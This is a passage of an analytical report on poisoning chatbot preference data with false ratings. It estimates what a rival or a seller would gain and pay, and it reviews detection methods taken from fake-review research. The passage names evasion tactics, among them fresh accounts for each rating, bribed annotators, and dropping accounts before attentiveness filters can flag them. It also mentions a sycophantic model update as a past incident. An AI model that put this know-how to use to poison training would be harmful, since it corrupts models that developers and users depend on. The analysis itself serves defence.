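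The experiments also used all of the false feedback in training. A commercial developer can discard suspicious ratings, combine feedback with other rewards and test the result before release. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess these safeguards. They told major AI providers about the weakness they had found.

Later training can also weaken the effect of false data. When Souly and colleagues continued training their models on honest text, the effect gradually faded, though at varying speeds that they could not explain. Most experiments on preference data measured the model right after training on the false feedback. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks might remove the change without knowing it, unless the attacker kept adding new ratings.

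*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training based on automatic checks has no preference labels for an attacker to falsify. For subjects that software cannot check, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO that remove some training records or give them less weight. It also proves limits on how much a given number of reversed labels can skew the training, whichever labels the attacker picks.

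The experiments show that false feedback can change a model in ways that general tests miss. They are a poor basis for predicting how many false ratings it would take to change a particular company's chatbot, and an attacker would also find that number hard to predict.

### Damage that spreads to other models

AI developers often train on text or pictures that other models produced, so false feedback could affect more than the model that received it. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's outputs. Each model's users select the outputs they like, as in Wei and Zhang's earlier work, but here all of them choose honestly.

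If only one model is involved, more honest selection makes it better for its users. With two, a change in the first model alters what the second learns, and the second model's outputs then feed back into the first. Zhang and colleagues prove that this loop can make honest selection less beneficial or even harmful.

The researchers tested this with two image models, one whose users liked warm colours and one whose users liked cool ones. In each round, they raised the share of user-selected pictures in the first model's training data from 50 to 60 per cent. This helped the first model as long as no more than 30 per cent of its generated training pictures came from the second. Above that share, the extra selection left its users less satisfied. The second model also tended to get worse for its users when all of its selected pictures came from the first.

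The effect was much weaker in a test with two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that reworded short texts. Each trained only on the other's outputs, yet their scores on their own tasks hardly changed. Damage may therefore spread mainly between models that do similar work, such as competing chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues did not study sabotage, so its effect on the attacker is an inference. If a developer corrupts a rival's model and then trains its own model on the rival's answers, its model could pick up the same faults. This could happen to the labs accused of copying Claude if they also gave it false feedback. Other companies that train on the rival's answers could be harmed too, including some that the attacker depends on.

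An attacker that had made a targeted change would know which subject to leave out of its own training data. General degradation would be harder to avoid, because the faults could appear anywhere in the rival's answers. A seller of vacuum cleaners has no model to damage, and it would benefit if other chatbots picked up the same false opinion of its competitor.

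## Estimating what a rival would pay

False feedback is cheap, so the amount a rival would pay for it depends mostly on how much it expects to gain and how much it would lose if the attack became public. Under rough assumptions, a large AI developer attacking a competitor with $50 billion in yearly revenue could expect to gain between $31,000 and $7.5 million. If exposure would cost the attacker $500 million, a 1.5 per cent chance of being exposed would cancel out even the larger gain.

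### How much a firm attacks its competitor

Alongside their study of hotels, Mayzlin and colleagues worked out how many fake reviews two competing firms should post. In their model, customers can see each firm's price and reviews, but not either product's true quality or which reviews are fake. Each firm can secretly praise itself, attack the other, or do both.

We can picture the customers standing at even intervals along a street, with firm A at one end and firm B at the other. Distance along the street represents differences in taste as well as location. A customer at one end who chooses the product at the other suffers inconvenience or disappointment equivalent to t dollars, so t measures how differentiated the products are. If t is small, a slight difference in apparent quality makes many customers switch.

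Suppose A's fake reviews make B look worse by e dollars. Some customers who slightly preferred B now choose A. Each step towards B's end of the street makes A less attractive and B more attractive, so the point dividing A's customers from B's moves towards B by e/(2t) of the street's length. A charges each new customer a price p, so its revenue rises by pe/(2t) for every customer in the market. The model leaves out production costs, so none of this revenue goes to serving the new customers.

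The attack costs A γe²/2, where γ reflects the damage A would suffer if it were caught. Because e is squared, each additional bit of faking costs more than the last. An owner can write the first fake review in their own style, but the thirtieth has to look different from the other 29 to avoid detection by the review site.

A should keep going until a little more faking costs as much as it earns. One more unit of e earns p/(2t) and costs γe, so the best level of attack is

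$$e = \frac{p}{2\gamma t}$$

The next table uses a price of $100 and invented values for the other terms. It assumes that customers take the reviews at face value.

| Situation | Fall in B's apparent quality | Share of the market that moves to A | A's gain after costs, per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2, t = $50 | $5 | 5% | $2.50 |
| Twice the damage if caught (γ = 0.4) | $2.50 | 2.5% | $1.25 |
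| Products half as differentiated (t = $25) | $10 | 20% | $10 |

The same formula applies to self-praise, with γ replaced by the damage to a firm caught praising itself. If being caught attacking a competitor would do twice as much damage, the firm should therefore attack half as much as it praises itself.

Firms that sell close substitutes usually can't charge $100, so the last row probably overstates the danger of close substitutes. In the simplest version of this market, with no fake reviews or production costs, competition brings the price down to t. The formula then gives e = 1/(2γ), which doesn't depend on how similar the products are. Similar products encourage attacks mainly where prices have stayed high.

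### Why firms fake when customers expect it

In the full model, customers know that both firms have a reason to cheat and can work out how much each will do it. In the first row of the table, they would expect A to make B look $5 worse, so they would add $5 back to their estimate of B. They would make the same choices as in a market without fake reviews, and both firms would have wasted their money.

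But if A stopped posting fake reviews, customers would still add $5 to B's apparent quality, and A would lose 5 per cent of the market. The same is true for B, so each firm spends $2.50 per customer on attacks just to keep its market share.

A chatbot's users can't make this kind of correction, because false feedback changes the product as well as its rating. The developer has to make the correction before training the model.

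The hotel model is also too simple for estimating what a rival would pay to attack an AI developer. It has only two firms, and γ combines the chance of getting caught with the damage that would follow. A company considering an attack would want to estimate the two separately.

### Two estimates for a large developer

The expected gain from making a rival's model worse is roughly

$$G = R \times s \times c \times m \times T \times q$$

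R is the rival's yearly revenue, and s is the share of sales it loses while its model is faulty. The attacker captures a fraction c of those lost sales and earns a profit margin m on them. T is the number of years until the rival repairs the model, and q is the probability that the false feedback survives filtering and testing.

The attacker then has to subtract the cost of the attack, K, and the expected penalty, which is the probability of exposure, π, multiplied by the resulting loss, L:

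$$\text{net gain} = G - K - \pi L$$

The most it should be willing to pay for the attack is G − πL. All the inputs in the following table are assumptions.

| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's yearly revenue | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Share of sales lost | 0.1% | 1% |
| Part the attacker captures | 30% | 30% |
| Profit margin | 50% | 50% |
| Time until repair | One month | Six months |
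| Probability that the feedback survives | 5% | 20% |
| **Expected gain** | **$31,000** | **$7.5 million** |
| **Break-even chance of exposure** | **0.006%** | **1.5%** |

In the lower estimate, the rival loses sales at a rate of $50 million a year. The attacker captures $15 million of that and keeps half as profit, or $7.5 million a year. One month of that profit is $625,000, and a 5 per cent chance of earning it is worth about $31,000.

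The attack would probably cost more than that. At the earlier prices, half a million false ratings, or 5 per cent of 10 million, would cost $275,000 with human recruits or $50,000 with AI agents. On the lower estimate, the attacker would lose money even if it had no chance of being caught.

On the higher estimate, whether an attack would be profitable depends on the chance of exposure and hardly at all on the cost of the ratings. The break-even figures assume that exposure would cost the attacker $500 million, which is 1 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company as large as its victim.

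| Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Most it would pay, lower estimate | Most it would pay, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $31,000 | $7.5 million |
| 0.1% | $500,000 | Nothing | $7 million |
| 1% | $5 million | Nothing | $2.5 million |
| 2% | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing |

On the lower estimate, the company would have to believe that fewer than one such attack in 16,000 ever becomes public before it went ahead. On the higher estimate, the limit is one in 67, or about 1.5 per cent, which is still low. The risk would reach about that level if five people knew about the plan and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing it.

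Doubling any one of the six inputs doubles the gain, so the inputs that matter most are the ones nobody can estimate closely. The higher estimate is 240 times the lower one because its figure for lost sales is ten times as large, its repair time is six times as long and its chance of success is four times as high.

These three inputs also depend on each other, because a more damaging fault is easier to notice. One that drives away one customer in a hundred is likely to fail testing, or to get urgent attention after release. With only a 5 per cent chance of getting through testing and a life of one month, it would be worth about $313,000. A subtler fault that cost the rival 0.1 per cent of its sales, but had a 20 per cent chance of getting through and lasted six months, would be worth $750,000. Both figures are more believable than $7.5 million, and an attacker would probably do better with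 a fault that few people notice.

### How readily consumers change providers

Consumers seem to leave AI services easily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analysed card payments by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. Between 20 and 45 per cent of subscribers remained after a year, depending on the provider, a lower rate than for many other subscriptions. Switching rose around major model releases. People also had much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general, and increasingly treated the services as substitutes.

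For comparison, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which companies that sell software to businesses kept a median of 91 per cent of their existing revenue in 2025. Part of the gap is due to the type of customer, since businesses change software less readily than people cancel a $20 subscription.

CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* seems to disagree. It cites PNC Bank data showing little turnover among subscribers, with AI subscriptions described as "getting stickier". Both accounts could be right if retention is improving from a low level, but Egan and colleagues' evidence is more useful for this calculation because it includes retention rates.

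Low loyalty makes an attack more valuable in one respect, because a customer who leaves over a one-month fault may not return after the developer fixes it. If subscribers cancel at a steady rate, annual retention of 20 to 45 per cent implies an average stay of about 7 to 15 months. On the lower estimate, an attacker who kept each captured customer that long would gain $230,000 to $470,000 instead of $31,000.

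Customers who switch easily can also leave the attacker. OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 set off a measurable spike in uninstalls, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, and Claude topped Apple's US App Store the same month. Uninstalls are a poor guide to lost revenue, especially since only 2.9 per cent of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026. Still, the episode suggests that some users quickly leave a company over conduct they dislike, and a company caught sabotaging a competitor could lose users the same way.

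### Businesses are harder to read

Market shares among businesses also change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time among American businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4 per cent of them paid for Anthropic's services and 32.3 per cent for OpenAI's. Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reports that OpenAI was gaining ground again by August.

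Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, reports that 16 per cent of businesses paid for both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Some may use different models for different teams, while others may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one. A company with both accounts can move its work to the other provider as soon as one model gets worse. Ramp (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes switching costs for coding models as "minimal".

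But a customer with two accounts may still use one far more than the other. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied businesses that connect their own software to AI models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. In any month, more than half of these businesses used a single model, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their use. They may not stay with that model for long, because the most popular model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, usually lost first place within a few months.

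Businesses that build AI agents may find it harder to leave a provider. In a survey described in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 52 of the 75 enterprises using OpenAI's agent tools had made them their main platform, compared with only 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's. A company would have to rebuild and retest its agents to leave its main platform, so a small decline in quality probably wouldn't make it switch. Google is trying to create a similar attachment among consumers. As Lisa describes, it began connecting its Gemini chatbot to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search at the start of 2026.

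The same survey provides a rough check on the assumption that an attacker captures 30 per cent of the sales its target loses. Of the 162 enterprises that named a main platform, 53 chose OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic. If customers leaving OpenAI split among the other platforms in those proportions, Google would get 36 per cent of them and Anthropic 17 per cent. The 30 per cent assumption is therefore reasonable for the largest competitors and too high for most others.

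*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to lower the estimate. Every major model launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, with little sign that models took users from each other. When OpenAI released a new model, Claude's user base grew too. If a good model takes few users from its competitors, a company may also gain few by making a competitor's model worse.

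Total user numbers can hide a lot of switching in a growing market, because new users replace those who leave. Egan and colleagues followed individual customers over time, so their evidence that people switch around the time of new releases is stronger than evidence from those totals. But it covers only paying consumers, whose subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and about 20 per cent of Anthropic's.

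AI companies generally don't train on data from business customers, so a competitor would mostly have to submit false ratings through consumer accounts and hope that the damage spread to the versions businesses use. In an attack on Anthropic, most of the revenue at stake would depend on that spread.

The 50 per cent margin may also be too high. Lisa quotes Yumei Dou, an AI investor, who says competition limits what providers can charge for flat subscriptions while each customer's use surges. A captured subscriber who uses the service heavily might bring in little profit.

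### How long a faulty model stays in use

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within four days of starting its release. A withdrawal that fast would reduce the lower estimate of the rival's expected gain from $31,000 to about $4,000, unless the customers who left did not return.

A less alarming fault can last much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noticed the increase but did not consider it especially alarming.

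The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the cause. OpenAI offered a "Nerdy" personality setting, and the reward it used to train that setting tended to score answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit had also spread to conversations that didn't use the setting.

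OpenAI retired the setting in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first clearly saw the pattern. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid it when helping programmers.

No attacker was involved, and OpenAI might have acted sooner if the goblins had been driving customers away. But the episode shows that a faulty reward can affect several versions of a model, even after people have noticed something odd. Six months is a plausible lifetime for a minor change in behaviour, but much less plausible for a fault that costs a company 1 per cent of its sales.

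### Competitors share the gain

As in the Threadless design contests, an attacker would share the benefit with competitors who did nothing. Konrad's *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) concluded that this free-rider problem makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it is more likely when there are few competitors.

On the higher estimate, an attack would bring in $25 million in a market of two companies, because the attacker would capture all of its rival's lost sales. With five companies, and those sales split evenly among the other four, the attacker would get $6.25 million, and with 11 it would get $2.5 million. The attacker's share shrinks as the number of companies grows, but it still bears the whole cost and all the risk of exposure. Each company would prefer that another carry out the attack, and Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, an overview of research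 on the subject, notes that with enough contestants nobody commits sabotage.

This protection is weaker than the number of AI companies suggests. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 creators of AI models on OpenRouter in December 2025, almost twice as many as in January. Most of the new ones specialised in open models, which together always accounted for less than 30 per cent of use. Most customers who leave a leading chatbot are likely to go to one of a few large companies, so each of these could still expect to gain a worthwhile share of them.

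In the models Amegashie surveys, contestants direct most of their sabotage at the most capable competitor, because that competitor is the greatest threat to everyone else. For AI, this suggests that the largest company would be the main target. The second-largest would be the likely attacker, since it would usually gain more of the leader's lost customers than anyone else.

### A seller with one close competitor

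The calculation is different for a seller who wants a chatbot to disparage a competing product. Suppose two small companies make similar vacuum cleaners, and one submits false ratings so that a popular assistant will criticise the other company's product. The figures below are also invented.

| Step | Assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor's yearly sales | | $20 million |
| Sales to people who ask this assistant about the product | 10% | $2 million |
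| Of those, sales lost because of the criticism | 20% | $400,000 |
| Part the attacker captures | 50% | $200,000 |
| Profit margin | 40% | $80,000 |
| Time until the criticism disappears | Six months | $40,000 |
| Probability that the false ratings work | 10% | $4,000 |

The second row is especially uncertain. By December 2025, 49 per cent of American consumers had used a conversational AI assistant, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Beyond the Try* (2026). For 10 per cent of buyers to ask this assistant about the vacuum cleaner, about a fifth of those users would have to do so. The true share of buyers could be much lower for a cheap product, or higher for an expensive one that people research carefully.

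The seller would gain only $4,000, but 200 false ratings would cost about $110. Even if it bought ten times as many to allow for filtering, it would pay about $1,100 and keep about $2,900. Planning could easily use up the rest, since two weeks of a manager's time at $50 an hour costs $4,000.

An agency could change this by working for many sellers at once, since it would only have to learn once how to get past a developer's checks. In the review market, Facebook groups that connect sellers with paid reviewers already do something similar. If an agency charged each seller a few hundred dollars, false feedback could become attractive to businesses that would never organise it themselves.

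The seller can also tolerate a higher risk of exposure than a large developer. If getting caught would cost it $200,000, the attack breaks even at a 2 per cent chance of exposure, before counting the cost of the ratings. For two famous products that each sell $1 billion a year, the same assumptions give the attacker an expected gain of $200,000. If exposure would cost it $50 million, the break-even chance falls to 0.4 per cent. Honest ratings of a famous product would also make the false ones less likely to work.

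The free-rider problem hardly affects a seller with one close competitor. But if ten companies made similar vacuum cleaners and one got the assistant to criticize another's, most of the customers the criticized company lost would go to the other eight. The attacker would do better to make the assistant praise its own product.

### When a rival might pay much more

The estimates include only profits earned while a fault lasts, but some companies may think they are competing for far more. If one developer could gain a lasting lead over all the others, delaying a rival even slightly could be extremely valuable. Suppose the winner's prize is worth $1 trillion and an attack raises the attacker's chance of winning by one in 10,000. The expected gain would be $100 million, enough to offset a 20 per cent chance of losing $500 million.

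Research on contests suggests that bigger prizes encourage sabotage. Amegashie describes experiments in which people sabotaged each other more as the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes widened. Researchers found more fouls in Spanish football after the reward for a win rose from two points to three. A study of 9,646 British horse races found more interference between competitors in handicap races, where better horses carry extra weight to even the field. This may be relevant to AI because the leading models have become similar in ability, so a small disadvantage could decide which one comes first.

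So far, chatbot customers leave easily and the most popular model keeps changing, so the market doesn't look like one with a permanent winner. Egan and colleagues expect competition to limit providers' pricing power unless one develops a much better model. But a company's decision would depend on what its leaders believe, and some may expect a decisive lead. They would also have to consider that exposure could lose them that lead.

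A government might pay more than a commercial attacker because it may want to weaken a foreign company even if no domestic company gains customers. On the higher estimate, the targeted company would lose an expected $50 million in sales, while a commercial attacker would make a profit of $7.5 million. A government that valued the damage at its full amount could therefore justify spending several times as much as a commercial attacker. It might also worry less about exposure, because it has no customers to lose.

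AI agents make attacks cheaper, but false ratings already cost little compared with the expected penalty. The agents may have a greater effect by reducing the number of people who know about an attack. If two people could run a campaign that once needed 20, and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing it, the risk of a leak would fall from about 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. On the higher estimate, that reduction is enough to make an unprofitable attack profitable.

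### Why most companies would pay less

A company would need to know the formula's inputs to use it, but an executive would be approving a plan that nobody could test on the rival's system beforehand or confirm afterwards.

Failed attacks also risk exposure. On the higher estimate, four attempts in five have no effect on the released model, but any of them could leave suspicious accounts or an employee willing to talk. Each repeated attempt creates more evidence. The risk can last for years after the rival has replaced the model, and the people who took part could also face legal trouble.

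For a large company that only wants more customers, these problems make $7.5 million look much too high. Each input behind that figure is possible, but they would rarely occur together, and the company would need to be unusually confident that it could keep the scheme secret. A government is more likely to pay that much, since neither the captured sales nor the lost customers matter much to it.

A commercial developer also has better uses for the money and the people. In Amegashie's simple model of two equal contestants, the possibility of sabotage leaves total effort unchanged, so every hour spent on sabotage replaces an hour of productive work. An AI developer that assigned engineers to an attack would have fewer improving its own model. The company can test improvements before release, sell them openly and keep them for the next version.

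## Detecting false feedback

Fear of exposure can deter a rival only if it believes someone could notice the attack. There is little published evidence on how well AI developers detect false feedback, but review platforms have been looking for fake reviews for two decades, and researchers have measured how well several of their methods work. Most of what platforms learn from accounts and the links between them should also help an AI developer, but their methods for analysing the text of reviews will help much less.

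The table uses the platforms' own published counts of what they remove. The figures for Amazon, Tripadvisor (2025) and Yelp come from their latest reports, and Google's come from Samantaray (2026), *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*.

| Platform and year | Reviews | What the company says it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Not given | "Hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes |
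| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 1 billion published | Over 292 million that broke its rules |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million submitted | 2.7 million fraudulent reviews, about 9% |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 22 million submitted | 11% removed, and another 17% not recommended |

A platform can count only the fakes it catches, so these figures don't show how many it misses. They can also rise for unrelated reasons. Yelp's removals rose from 3 per cent of reviews in 2024 to 11 per cent in 2025, but the 2025 figure includes reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed their writers' accounts. It closed more than 1.3 million accounts that year, mainly because of a wave of fake airline phone lines.

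### Purchase verification

A verified-purchase label makes a fake review more expensive and gives the platform a payment to investigate, but Amazon sellers get around this by refunding the people they recruit to write fake reviews.

Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, looked for signs of such recruitment in public review data. Their method found 92.2 per cent of the recruited reviewers they already knew about from other evidence. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had advertised in Facebook recruitment groups. In a large collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, about one in eight verified five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, belonged to a suspicious group. Some of these reviews may be honest, since a real customer can buy a product whose seller also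 recruits, but the "verified" label doesn't keep recruited reviewers out.

Discarding every unverified review would also remove many honest ones, and could remove much of a site's genuine criticism. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses, 40 per cent of them unverified. For the same company, unverified reviews averaged about one star lower than verified ones. Some may be attacks, but dissatisfied customers may also prefer to stay anonymous, and businesses may invite only happy customers to leave verified reviews.

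### Text analysis

People are now very bad at recognising reviews written by AI. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 300 British adults saw a mixture of real Amazon reviews and AI-written ones in the same style. They were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and language models did no better. The test used only 50 reviews, but its result is consistent with other evidence. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which people identified AI-written personal descriptions 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent, although people who use language models daily for writing do much better.

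Participants in the review experiment were too suspicious of praise and especially likely to mistake fake criticism for real criticism. A moderator with the same biases would be worse at spotting a company's fake criticism of a competitor than its fake praise of itself.

Specialised software can do better. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a commercial detector checked 2,295 Etsy product listings written before ChatGPT existed and labelled none of them mostly AI-written. That suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.15 per cent for listings. Reviews may be harder to classify because detectors generally do better with longer text, and Trustpilot reviews average 33 words.

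Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would flag honest reviews and miss fake ones written by hand. Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety told CNBC that most AI-written reviews come from real travellers who want to polish their writing. Tripadvisor still removed 214,000 AI-written reviews in 2024, because it doesn't want its reviews to sound alike. Yelp also forbids them and filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected cases in 2025. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, the economist Brett Hollenbeck explains that paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to sound authentic, which is why many text-based methods work badly.

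Lerman and colleagues tried to measure the effect of AI without identifying any AI-written text. They compared Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released models. Afterwards, one-star ratings rose by about 3 per 1,000 among unverified reviews, relative to verified ones. New models caused most of the change, and price cuts had little effect. The researchers think firms were probably using AI to attack competitors.

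If they are right, cheap AI may be making attacks more common, though self-praise still accounted for 54 per cent of the fraud Tripadvisor caught in 2024. But honest customers could have used the new models to write complaints they would not otherwise have bothered to write. Trustpilot's filters might also remove fake praise more effectively than fake criticism, which would hide any rise in self-praise. The researchers had expected AI-written text to be more uniform, but they found no significant increase in similarity among the reviews.

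### Accounts, timing and shared reviewers

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of evidence on the same products, which were the roughly 1,500 from the earlier study of Facebook recruitment and 2,714 competing products. The researchers trained software on 80 per cent of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Evidence used | Overall accuracy | Buyers of fake reviews found | Other products wrongly flagged |
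|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar records | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Shared reviewers | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| All of these, plus images | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The timing evidence includes long gaps in a product's reviews followed by many at once. Platforms can also use private records that the researchers couldn't see. Amazon checks sign-in activity, review history and links to other accounts. Yelp placed 363 warnings on business pages in 2025 after finding, for example, many suspicious positive reviews from a single internet address. Google pauses new reviews of a business when it sees a sudden spike in spam.

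A faker can avoid some of these checks by spreading reviews out over time. Platforms tend to be more cautious with new accounts, but He and colleagues found signs that experienced reviewers were posting many of the fakes. A sudden burst of reviews can also have an innocent cause. When a business goes viral, Yelp sometimes stops people from posting about it, including those who really ate there that week.

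Shared reviewers can be found by building a network that links any two products reviewed by the same person. An ordinary saucepan's reviewers come from among Amazon's millions of customers, whereas sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook draw on the same limited pool of people, so their products are densely linked. The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which is the proportion of pairs among a product's linked products that are also linked to each other. For example, if a product is linked to ten others, those ten form 45 possible pairs, and if 36 of those pairs share a reviewer, the coefficient is 0.8.

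This was only one percentage point more accurate than using ratings and timing. Its main advantage is that it is hard to evade. A seller can easily reword or delay a review, but to stay out of the cluster, the seller would have to find recruits whom no other seller uses.

The researchers also used software to sort all 65,000 products in Amazon's home and kitchen category into 20 groups, without giving the software data on which sellers had bought reviews. Two groups, with 3.4 per cent of the products, contained about 70 per cent of the suspected buyers. The researchers' own software had identified those suspects, so this result is less convincing than the test on known buyers.

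The shared-reviewer test wrongly flagged about one in six of the other products. He et al. warn that banning suspected products could also encourage sellers to buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it banned. They suggest moving suspected products down the search results instead.

### What works for preference data

An AI developer has much the same account records as a review platform, including when people sign in, where they connect from and when they submit ratings. It could also map which subjects share raters, as a platform can map which products share reviewers. Suppose the same 40 accounts rate answers about an obscure vacuum cleaner, a little-known accounting program and a small hotel in Leeds. An agency working for all three sellers is a better explanation than 40 people sharing these interests.

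A company running a single campaign would be harder to find through reviewer networks. It could open a new account for every rating, which would less than double its costs. No one seems to have published tests of reviewer networks on preference data, so their accuracy on Amazon is only a rough guide.

Text is much less useful for detecting false feedback than for detecting fake reviews, because a thumbs-down contains no text and the model wrote the answer being rated. The developer can read the user's question, and hundreds of nearly identical questions about one brand would look suspicious, but an AI agent can easily vary the wording. Review platforms can sometimes check whether a reviewer stayed at a hotel, but an AI developer has no similar fact to check when someone says they preferred one answer to another.

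The closest equivalent of a verified purchase is a paid subscription. If a developer counted only subscribers' ratings, 100 accounts would cost an attacker about $2,000 for one month at $20 each, compared with $50 for phone verification. Most AI companies could afford that. The developer would also lose free users' ratings.

### Testing whether people judge carefully

Contractors can include test comparisons for which the developer already knows the better answer. An annotator who clicks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right. But a bribed annotator who lies only about one brand will get them all right unless a test comparison concerns that brand.

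Another check is to give several annotators the same comparisons and see who often disagrees with the others. If honest opinion splits 80 to 20 on each comparison, two honest annotators will agree 68 per cent of the time, while someone who always picks the less popular answer will agree with an honest annotator only 20 per cent of the time. With eight shared comparisons, this check can catch about 80 per cent of such people while wrongly flagging about 2 per cent of honest annotators.

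If honest opinion splits 55 to 45, honest annotators agree with each other 50.5 per cent of the time, and saboteurs agree with them 45 per cent of the time. Catching 80 per cent of the saboteurs would then take about 500 shared comparisons, even if the developer accepted wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest annotators. This check is therefore weakest on questions that divide people, where false feedback also has the most influence. It can also penalise an honest person with unusual taste.

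Neither method suits ratings from ordinary users, because they choose their own questions and the developer can't make them judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model. Someone who reads carefully should prefer the stronger model more often. If w is the proportion of careful users' choices that favour the stronger model, and a is a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful reading, then

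$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + a\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If w is 74 per cent, a careful user picks the stronger model 74 per cent of the time, a half-attentive user 62 per cent and a random clicker 50 per cent. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and trains only on ratings from the more attentive users.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 ratings each and kept the 80 per cent who seemed most attentive. Across four tests, models trained on the filtered data beat the original model in 64 to 73 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 to 67 per cent for models trained on all the data. Discarding too many users left too little data, and the best cutoff depended on how many users were careless. The method barely helped when both answers came from equally good models, because careful and careless users then made similar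 choices.

The method assumes that the worst users click at random. A saboteur who always picked the worse answer would favour the weaker model and look even less attentive than a random clicker, so the method should catch crude attempts to make a model worse in general. But someone who rates honestly except on one subject would look attentive and keep their influence. The method also needs a fairly long history. After 50 ratings, a user who favours the stronger model 74 per cent of the time is easy to tell from one who does so 50 per cent of the time. After ten ratings the difference often isn't clear, and an attacker can stop using each account at that point.

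### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, deals with organised voting in a different way. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate them. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so a large group that always votes together can't get one published on its own. The system fits every rating to the formula

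$$\text{rating} \approx m + g_u + q_n + v_u v_n$$

Here m is the average rating, g is how generously the user usually rates, and q is the quality of the note. The two v terms place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice is mostly political. If only one side likes a note, the v terms account for its support and q stays low. X normally shows a note only if q is above 0.40.

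*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used past ratings to test how easily a group could fake this agreement with accounts that only appeared to disagree with each other. With fewer than ten ratings, the group could push up to 10.7 per cent of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The attack would cost about $30 per note, nearly all of it for accounts.

The test covered only the central formula, not X's other protections, so the real system was probably harder to manipulate. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. It also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and asks for more ratings if the score falls too far. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and during the project X added another check. It now recalculates scores using only ratings it requested from contributors, and doesn't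 display a note if the new score differs too much from the original. If X requested ratings from a random 1 per cent of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, costing roughly $3,000 per note.

AI developers could copy this check fairly easily, because they already ask some users to compare two answers. They could see whether those choices agree with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people volunteer. For a subject that users rarely ask about, developers would have to show the same answers to other randomly chosen people, because the attacker may be the only one asking.

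Requiring agreement across viewpoints is less promising. In the data studied, only 7.9 per cent of notes had reached "helpful" status, and 88 per cent did not yet have enough agreement. A developer that was equally strict would throw away most of its preference data. It would also need to know which groups usually disagree about products such as vacuum cleaners.

### Looking for false records in the training data

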